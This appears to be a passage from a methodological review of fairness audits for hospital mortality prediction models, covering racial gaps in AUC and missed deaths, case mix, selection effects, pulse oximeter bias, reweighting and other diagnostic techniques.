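Models that prompt conversations about goals of care usually predict death over months, and audits of them tend to find racial differences in missed deaths rather than in AUC. In *Evaluating equity in performance*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023) examined 58,464 admissions to three urban hospitals in 2017. They found no consistent racial differences in the c-statistic, which equals AUC for a yes-or-no outcome. But the share of deaths the model missed was 4.9 percentage points higher among Black patients than among White patients (interval 2.3 to 7.8), and the false positive rate was 6.0 points lower among Black patients. Hispanic patients showed a similar pattern.

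A model can produce this pattern by giving one group lower scores, and a permutation test of within-group AUC would not detect that difference in scores. Missed deaths matter more for a hospital that uses the model to offer palliative care, because the patients it misses may never get the offer.

*Development of a Mortality Prediction Model for Incarcerated Adults* reports a similar result. At a cut-off of 5% risk of death within two years, the model identified 40% of deaths among Hispanic people and 51% among White people. By a rough calculation, the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.06).

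Auditors at Stanford tested two models that predict death within 12 months. Instead of waiting for deaths, they asked doctors whether a patient's death within a set period would surprise them, and used the answers as the outcome. Among cancer inpatients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors, one model flagged 27% overall but only two of the 22 Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "other". The model may have underestimated these patients' risk, or the doctors may have overestimated it. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months, including 48 for processing and analysing the data.

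### What an 80% criterion can show

Ganta and colleagues concluded that there was "no statistical evidence of racial bias" in their cancer model. They compared every pair of racial groups on three rates: the share of deaths the model caught, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged, and the share of all patients it flagged. The model passed a comparison if the ratio of the two groups' rates was between 0.80 and 1.25. Clinical leaders who planned to introduce the model chose this range in advance.

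For all six pairs of groups, the difference in these rates and both ends of its confidence interval fell within the chosen margin. This works much like an equivalence test, so it supports the claim that the rates differ by less than that margin among the Asian, Black, White and "other or unknown" groups more strongly than an ordinary non-significant difference would.

The criterion allows wide gaps, though. The model caught 70% of deaths among White patients, and it would also have passed if it had caught only 57% in another group, missing 43% of that group's deaths instead of 30%. For a better model, the criterion allows an even larger relative difference in missed deaths. A model that caught 95% of deaths in one group and 77% in another would pass, even though it missed more than four times as large a share in the second.

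With a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11, the comparison between Black and White patients failed on two of the three rates. The model wrongly flagged 32% of Black survivors and 28% of White survivors. Ganta and colleagues consider this a minor problem because a false alarm leads only to a conversation, but they warn that doctors could learn to ignore the model for some patients after repeated false alarms.

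The criterion does not cover calibration, and auditors cannot use a ratio to find a gap in a group they did not examine. The test set included 602 deaths among Hispanic patients, enough to detect an AUC gap of about 0.04, but the study compared patients only by race and recorded Hispanic ethnicity separately.

### Differences between hospitals

Moving a model to another hospital can change its AUC by more than any of the well-measured racial gaps. When Ismukhamedova and colleagues applied their model elsewhere without retraining, its AUC fell from 0.897 in Boston to 0.833 in Bern, 0.774 at Stanford and 0.727 in eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals. Much of the loss in eICU occurred because only 18% of the model's inputs could be reconstructed there. With one inconsistent rule for filling in missing values, the eICU AUC was 0.594 instead of 0.727.

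The AUC of the model that Röösli and colleagues tested fell less, from 0.861 in Boston to 0.827 at Stanford, and rose to 0.872 after retraining. Both models came from a single hospital, so these figures don't show how much hospitals differ in general.

Using data from 179 eICU hospitals, researchers took the ten with the most intensive care stays, trained a simple mortality model at each and tested it at the others. The middle half of the AUCs ranged from 0.778 to 0.832. The researchers also combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and compared the share of deaths the model missed in that group with the share it missed among all other patients. The typical difference was 9 percentage points, and the middle half ranged from 5 to 17. The model missed a larger share of deaths in the combined group at some hospitals and a smaller share at others.

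Small samples explain part of this. When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions, the typical racial difference fell to 4 points, and the middle half of the AUCs narrowed to between 0.795 and 0.813. The measure also ignores the direction of a difference, so chance alone would make it greater than zero at every hospital. Still, the direction varied between hospitals, so a gap found in Boston may not exist elsewhere, and finding no gap there doesn't justify using a model in another city.

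### Whether the results conflict

The audits differ from the sepsis audit in four ways, and some of these could explain the different results better than others.

Most of the intensive care audits tested models that predict death in hospital, as the sepsis audit did, or death in intensive care. These outcomes overlap heavily, so the choice between them is unlikely to turn a gap of 0.30 into one of 0.03. The cancer and care-planning models predict death over a much longer period, so they are weaker evidence for or against the same gaps.

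The sepsis classifiers had three inputs (age, SOFA and SIRS), while the neural network in the 30-day study had more than 1,500. A model with more information could rank Asian patients well even if those three inputs could not. But SOFA-2 is a single score that doesn't use age, and it had an AUC of 0.74 among Asian patients. Having few inputs therefore does not by itself explain why the sepsis classifiers ranked Asian patients poorly, unless revising SOFA changed how well it performs in this group.

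None of the four larger audits was limited to patients with sepsis, so they can't rule out a gap specific to sepsis. They also treated missing data differently. Wang and colleagues excluded every patient with a missing value, whereas Ellen and colleagues counted missing parts of the score as normal, including the liver component, which was missing for 58% of patients.

If the gaps Ellen and colleagues found were the true ones, about 4% of studies the size of the sepsis audit would be at least as far off as it was on the Asian gap, and about 9% would be on the Hispanic gap. These percentages overstate the disagreement, because Asian and Hispanic patients were singled out only after they turned out to have the largest gaps of five groups.

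The Hispanic results are therefore compatible, and chance is the simplest explanation for the difference. The Asian results are harder to reconcile, but the conflict is not strong enough to show that sepsis patients are a special case. The SOFA-2 interval extends to −0.08, so a small gap for Asian patients is still possible in intensive care generally. A gap of 0.30 would have to be specific to sepsis patients, the three inputs or the patients left after exclusions, and the only direct evidence for it is the ranking of six deaths.

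## Why a model can rank patients less well in one group

If a larger study confirmed that a model ranks Asian patients less well than White patients, the cause might be the model or the records it learned from. But a gap can also appear when both are sound, because some groups are harder to rank than others. If everyone in a group has a similar risk of death, even perfect risk estimates can't reliably rank the patients who die above those who survive.

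### A gap without a fault

The next table shows two invented groups of 1,000 patients. The model gives each patient a score equal to their true risk of death.

| True risk | Patients in A | Deaths in A | Patients in B | Deaths in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 400 | 20 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 600 | 120 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 1,000 | 140 |

The death rate is 14% in both groups and the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the AUC is 0.76 in group A and 0.65 in group B. In group A, 50 of the 140 patients who died had the top score, as did only 50 of the 860 survivors. In group B, 120 of the 140 patients who died had the same score as 480 of the 860 survivors. With enough patients, a permutation test would correctly find this gap significant, because the AUCs do differ.

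The groups differ only in case mix, meaning the distribution of illness severity, age and other risk factors among their patients. Case mix could also affect real audits. SOFA-2 ranked older patients much less well than younger ones, so a racial group with a larger share of older patients could have a lower AUC for that reason alone.

However, a patient's "true risk" depends on which inputs the model has. Suppose the 600 patients in group B with a 20% risk are a mixture of 400 with a 5% risk and 200 with a 50% risk, and only a blood test that the model doesn't use can tell them apart. The number of deaths is the same, and the original scores are still perfectly calibrated. Adding the blood test would raise the AUC in group B from 0.65 to 0.80. Better inputs may therefore remove a gap that nobody can remove with the present ones.

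### The best possible predictor

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that auditors should usually expect unequal performance. Even the best possible predictor, which gives each patient the true risk among all patients with the same inputs, generally performs unequally when groups contain different kinds of patients. They therefore call equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness. Social conditions that damage health are one reason groups have different illnesses, and Pfohl and colleagues don't regard the differences between patients as natural or harmless.

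Pfohl and colleagues' formal results cover measures that average a value over individual patients, such as accuracy. AUC is an average over pairs of patients, so the results don't apply to it directly, but part of the argument still does. If scores and outcomes have the same joint distribution in two groups (the strong null), every measure calculated from scores and outcomes, including AUC, must be equal in both groups. The paper examines six ways in which groups can differ, and the best possible predictor doesn't guarantee this condition in any of them. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee equal AUCs, though they may still be equal. In the paper's simulations, AUC followed much the same pattern as the other measures.

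Suppose two groups have different death rates, but patients who die have the same distribution of inputs in both groups, and so do survivors. A model that doesn't use race will then have the same AUC in both groups, though usually not the same accuracy. This is because its scores will have the same distribution in both groups among patients who die, and also among survivors, and AUC depends only on those distributions, not on how many patients die.

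### Covariate shift, outcome shift and selection

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between groups, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk whatever their group. For example, one group's patients might be older, but two 75-year-olds with the same test results would have the same risk of death regardless of race. Adding race to the inputs would not improve the best possible model, but that model could still have a lower AUC in one group.

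Under outcome shift, the groups have the same distribution of inputs, but the same inputs correspond to different risks. For example, one group might have more chronic kidney disease, which isn't one of the model's inputs. High blood creatinine adds points to SOFA whether the kidneys failed yesterday or years ago, so the same SOFA score could mean a different risk of death in that group. In this case, developers could build a better model by including race or the factors it stands in for.

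Selection means that the patients in the data differ from the patients for whom a hospital will use the model. An intensive care database, for example, leaves out patients treated on an ordinary ward. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best predictor learned from selected patients remains correct for everyone if selection depends only on the model's inputs. It can fail if selection also depends on the outcome, or on signs of illness that doctors saw but that are not among the model's inputs.

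Real data can contain any mixture of these causes. Pfohl and colleagues used Californian census data to predict public health insurance coverage and income above $50,000, and compared models with and without race and ethnicity as an input. For insurance, adding race improved predictions in nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs did not generally explain the gaps in performance. For income, adding race helped less, and differences in the other inputs explained more of the gaps. The study used no hospital data, so it can't show which pattern is more common in mortality models.

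### Faults in the model

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's prediction error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Bias is the extra error from using a type of model too rigid to fit the group, and variance is the extra error from training on one limited sample. Their proof covers error rates and squared error, not AUC, but the division is still useful for choosing a remedy. Better inputs reduce noise, a more flexible model reduces bias, and more training patients reduce variance.

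Having few training patients does not always harm a group. The training set in the sepsis audit had only 129 Asian patients, but the logistic regression had only four numbers to estimate: an intercept and one weight each for age, SOFA and SIRS. If these inputs were related to death in the same way in every group, fitting the model to the 2,912 White patients would have given it nearly everything it needed to rank Asian patients.

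Adding more patients from a group to the training data may not improve a model's performance in that group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) discusses a study of chest X-rays in which models trained only on women still did worse in women than in men for some diseases, including collapsed lung. Breast tissue obscures part of the image, which may make the task harder. Petersen and colleagues distinguish between a task that is harder in one group and a model that performs worse in that group than it could.

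Having few training patients from a group matters more when the inputs relate to death differently in that group. White patients made up 72% of the sepsis training set, so the weights mostly reflect how well each input predicted death for them. If age mattered much more among Asian patients and SOFA much less, the model would rank Asian patients in the wrong order.

If the Asian AUC of 0.49 were real, a difference of this kind would explain it better than case mix. A model calibrated within a group can't have an AUC below 0.5 there, and its AUC is close to 0.5 only if nearly all the patients have similar scores or a few unusual patients account for most of the variation in scores. But sepsis patients of any race vary in age and organ failure. Case mix alone could plausibly cause an AUC gap of a few hundredths, but it is very unlikely to cause one of 0.29.

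### Inaccurate measurements and missing tests

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it can read too high in people with darker skin. As a result, some patients have hidden hypoxaemia, or low arterial oxygen despite an acceptable oximeter reading. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes an intensive care study in which this affected 3.6% of White patients, 6.2% of Black patients and 6.6% of Asian and American Indian patients. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* covers 87,971 patients from five databases and links hidden hypoxaemia to later organ dysfunction and death. A model that relies on the oximeter would therefore miss this warning sign more often in some groups.

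The effect on AUC depends on whether the error is the same for every patient. If the device read two points too high for everyone in a group, logistic regression would shift all their scores by the same amount on its log-odds scale. This would worsen calibration but would not change the ranking within the group. Errors that vary from patient to patient affect the ranking more. The review also describes a study of surgical patients in which readings averaged 0.6 percentage points too high for Black patients and 0.2 too low for White patients. The errors also varied more among Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, compared with 6.3 among White patients. SOFA normally uses oxygen measured directly in arterial blood, so this problem is less likely to affect the sepsis classifiers than other models.

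Staff may also test some groups less often. A model that treats a missing result as normal gives too low a score to a very ill patient whom nobody tested. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared testing in Black and White emergency patients matched on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) studied how often staff measured lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to tissues, in MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis. An auditor can make the same kind of comparison for each laboratory test the model uses.

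### How selection and recording can lower AUC

The next table shows how changes in hospital practice could affect the AUC for Group A from the worked example. Each row assumes that nothing else changes for the group and that the model is not retrained.

| Change in group A | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Half the patients at 50% risk miss a test, so the model scores them at 20% | 0.74 |
| Staff record no race for half the patients at 50% risk, so they drop out of the group | 0.73 |
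| Half the deaths at 50% risk happen after discharge, so the patients count as survivors | 0.70 |
| Intensive care admits nobody at 5% risk, and the audit covers only intensive care | 0.64 |

The last change has the largest effect because it removes the patients who were easiest to rank below the others. Doctors don't apply such a strict rule, but their decisions may differ by group. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 425,087 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV to estimate the risk of death at which doctors admit a patient to intensive care.

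| Group | Estimated threshold (95% interval) | Share admitted to intensive care | Death rate in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6.4% (5.5–7.3) | 5.4% | 14.6% |
| White | 4.7% (4.5–4.9) | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Black | 3.9% (3.6–4.2) | 4.3% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% (3.1–4.3) | 3.7% | 8.4% |

If these estimates are right, Asian patients in intensive care include fewer people at low risk, which could make them harder to rank. The difference in thresholds is modest, so it more plausibly explains the 0.03 gap that Ellen and colleagues found than the 0.30 gap between Asian and White patients in the sepsis audit. It also can't explain the audit's Hispanic gap, because the Hispanic threshold was the lowest of the four and should have had the opposite effect.

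The estimates depend on strong assumptions. Sadhuka and colleagues assume that doctors in effect compare each patient's risk of death with a single threshold for the patient's group. Their model also doesn't use age to estimate risk in the emergency department, so differences in age between groups could distort the thresholds. They found a similar difference between women and men and caution that they can't explain it with the model. One possible explanation unrelated to bias is that some patients more often arrive when intensive care is nearly full.

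The outcome can also mean different things in different groups. The sepsis audit counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who left for hospice care and died two days later would have counted as a survivor. If families in one group choose hospice more often, more of that group's deaths will be counted as survivals, and many of these patients will have had high scores. The model will seem to have wrongly ranked them above patients who died in hospital.

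Petersen and colleagues warn that errors in recorded outcomes are hard to find. Purely random errors make a model look worse than it is. Systematic errors can also teach the model the wrong pattern, and a test set with the same errors will not reveal it.

Recorded race may depend on the outcome too. In the sepsis audit, 165 of the 714 patients in the "other" category, which included people of unspecified race, died (23%), compared with 14% of White patients. Of the 332 patients whose marital status was unknown, 31% died. Wang and colleagues did not investigate why, but some patients may have been too ill for staff to complete their records, as Ellen and colleagues suggested for SOFA-2. If a tenth of the deaths in the "other" category were those of Asian patients, the study's Asian deaths would rise from 26 to about 42. The sickest Asian patients would then be missing from the Asian group,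 which could lower its AUC as in the table.

### Reweighting to a common case mix

To find out whether case mix explains a gap, an auditor can give the comparison group the same mix of patients. Pfohl and colleagues do this with weights, and their method can be adapted to compare Asian with White patients:

1. Use the model's inputs to estimate each patient's probability of being Asian rather than White.
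2. Weight each White patient by the probability of being Asian divided by the probability of being White, so that White patients who resemble the Asian patients count for more.
3. Calculate a weighted AUC for White patients, in which each pair counts as the product of its two patients' weights.
4. Subtract this from the Asian AUC.

In the worked example, the auditor would give each group A patient a weight of 2/3 at 5% risk, 2 at 20% risk, and 0 at 50% risk. Group A's AUC would then fall to 0.65, the same as group B's. The auditor could not weight group B to match group A, because group B has no patients at 50% risk. The method needs the groups' risks to overlap, and it works best when the larger group is weighted.

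Reweighting also assumes that the auditor has chosen the right variables. Even with the right variables, removing the gap does not show that the model is sound. Suppose a model ranks old patients badly because its developer fitted it poorly, and one group has more old patients. Weighting by age would remove the gap, even though a better model would have helped that group. Pfohl and colleagues give the same warning about models that fit the data badly.

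Wang and colleagues did not report age, SOFA or SIRS by race, so this analysis would require the patient data. Even then, it would rest on six deaths among Asian patients.

### Calibration by group

Another way to allow for case mix is to calculate the AUC that a model should have if its predicted risks are correct. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% counts as 0.2 of a death and 0.8 of a survivor:

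model-based AUC = (total weight of correctly ordered pairs + half the weight of ties) ÷ total weight of all pairs

Here the weight of a pair is one patient's predicted risk multiplied by the other patient's predicted chance of survival, and the calculation uses no recorded outcomes. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, extend the idea to the whole ROC curve. They illustrate it with a one-input model applied to populations where the input varies half as much, has half the effect on risk, or both.

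| Variation in the input | Effect on risk | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Half | Same | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Same | Half | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Half | Half | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The observed AUC falls to 0.641 both when the patients are more alike and when the input matters less. It differs from the model-based AUC only when the input matters less, because the model's predicted risks are then wrong.

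An auditor could make this comparison in each racial group, but should also compare the number of deaths with the number predicted. The two AUCs can be almost identical even when a model gets everyone's odds of death wrong by the same factor, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues combine both checks in one test. Neither check can show whether better inputs exist, such as the blood test in group B.

Two groups can also have equal AUCs when the model is wrong for one of them. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) examined a permutation test that compares a model's AUC in new patients with its AUC after shuffling patients between the original and new data. This test refits the model after each shuffle, unlike one that shuffles race labels, but differences in case mix can make the results of either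 test misleading. In one simulation, the new patients varied more and the input had a weaker effect. These changes cancelled out, leaving the AUC at 0.92 when a correct model would have had 0.96, and the test detected a difference in at most 3% of samples. When the only change was that the new patients varied less, the model was still correct, but its AUC fell to 0.88 and the test detected a difference in up to 39% of samples.

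They found a similar problem with a model that predicts death after brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial used to build it and 0.72 in another study, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.90. But patients in the other study varied more, and the model-based AUC there was 0.77, so an auditor who looked only for a drop in AUC would have missed the fault.

### Refitting with group information

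If inputs predict death differently in different groups, a model that lets their weights differ by race should rank patients better. To build one, the auditor can add interactions between race and inputs such as age or SOFA to a logistic regression, or fit a separate model for each group. Adding race without interactions shifts the log-odds of everyone in a group by the same amount. That can correct the group's average risk, but it doesn't change the ranking within the group unless the other weights also change.

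The refitted model should then be tested on patients who were not in its training data. A clear improvement in the group's AUC suggests that the original weights were wrong for that group. A lack of improvement is hard to interpret, because the new model may have been trained on too few patients. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary work that separate models increased errors in every group, and most of Liu and Luo's single-group models also did worse. The whole sepsis study included only 26 deaths among Asian patients, so refitting the model for that group could reveal only a large difference in weights.

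An improvement doesn't show that race itself affects the risk of death. Race may stand in for chronic illness, late arrival at hospital or differences in treatment. A hospital that doesn't want race in its model can use the refit only to check whether a factor is missing, then look for that factor and measure it directly.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a group's error changes as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues fit it with:

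error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training patients, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If two groups' curves approach the same δ, more patients should close the gap. If one group has a higher δ, lowering it requires different inputs or a different type of model.

Chen and colleagues used this method on a model that predicted hospital death from the clinical notes of 25,879 MIMIC-III patients. As the training set grew, errors fell in every ethnic group and some of the differences between groups shrank. Group size alone did not explain the differences, since Hispanic patients had the lowest error but made up only 3.4% of the data, while White patients were by far the largest group.

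Differences between ethnic groups were larger among patients with certain diseases. Error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups for cancer patients, and from 5% to 20% for heart patients. A developer could start by looking for extra inputs for these patients.

The method assumes that new patients will resemble existing ones and that the curve will keep its shape. Chen and colleagues caution that δ is often hard to estimate, because the part of the error that shrinks with more data usually makes up most of the error at practical sample sizes. An auditor could plot AUC instead of error, but the curve would be very unsteady for a group with six deaths in the test set.

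### Chart review

A patient recorded as a survivor may have died at home the next day. Statistical methods can't show this, so someone has to read the records and, where possible, check them against a death register. Reviewers can look at patients who died despite low scores or survived despite high ones, and check for discharge to hospice, missing tests, conflicting entries for race, and warning signs in the notes that the model did not use.

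The sepsis audit would be a good place to try chart review, because its result depends on only six deaths among Asian patients and MIMIC-III includes clinical notes. Reviewers should also read the charts of similar White patients, without seeing the scores or recorded race where possible. Otherwise, they may find reasons for an error only in the group where they expect one. Chart review assumes that staff wrote down what mattered, which is doubtful if they documented some groups' care less fully.

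### Matching the remedy to the cause

The causes call for different remedies, and more than one may apply.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients have similar risks | Gap disappears after reweighting, and calibration is good | Find inputs that separate patients with similar scores |
| Too few training patients | The group's error is still falling as training data grow | Add patients from the group or use a simpler model |
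| Inputs predict death differently | Poor calibration in the group, or a better AUC with interactions | Let the weights differ, or measure the missing factor |
| Inaccurate measurements | Larger errors when checked against a more accurate test | Use the more accurate test or a better device |
| Missing tests | Similar patients get fewer tests | Test consistently, and don't treat missing results as normal |
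| Selection into intensive care | Admission thresholds differ | Include patients from the wards and emergency department |
| Deaths after discharge | Death registers or charts reveal them | Count all deaths within a fixed period |
| Unrecorded race | High death rate among patients of unknown race | Ask patients or relatives, and report this group separately |

Forcing the AUCs to be equal is a poor remedy for any of these causes. Petersen and colleagues object to "levelling down", which closes a gap by making a model worse for the group it serves best. They argue that equal performance should still be the goal, and that better measurements can often bring models closer to it. In one of their examples, researchers retrained skin disease models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, which greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours.

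Pfohl and colleagues are right that a gap in AUC doesn't prove a model is faulty. But even an unavoidable gap matters to the patients the model ranks less well. Suppose staff can give extra attention to 100 patients in each of the two invented groups. In group A, they would choose the 100 patients at 50% risk, 50 of whom die. In group B, they would have to pick 100 of the 600 patients with a score of 20%, and only about 20 of those would die. If the unused blood test could identify 200 patients in group B at 50% risk, staff could choose 100 of them instead, and about 50 of those would die.
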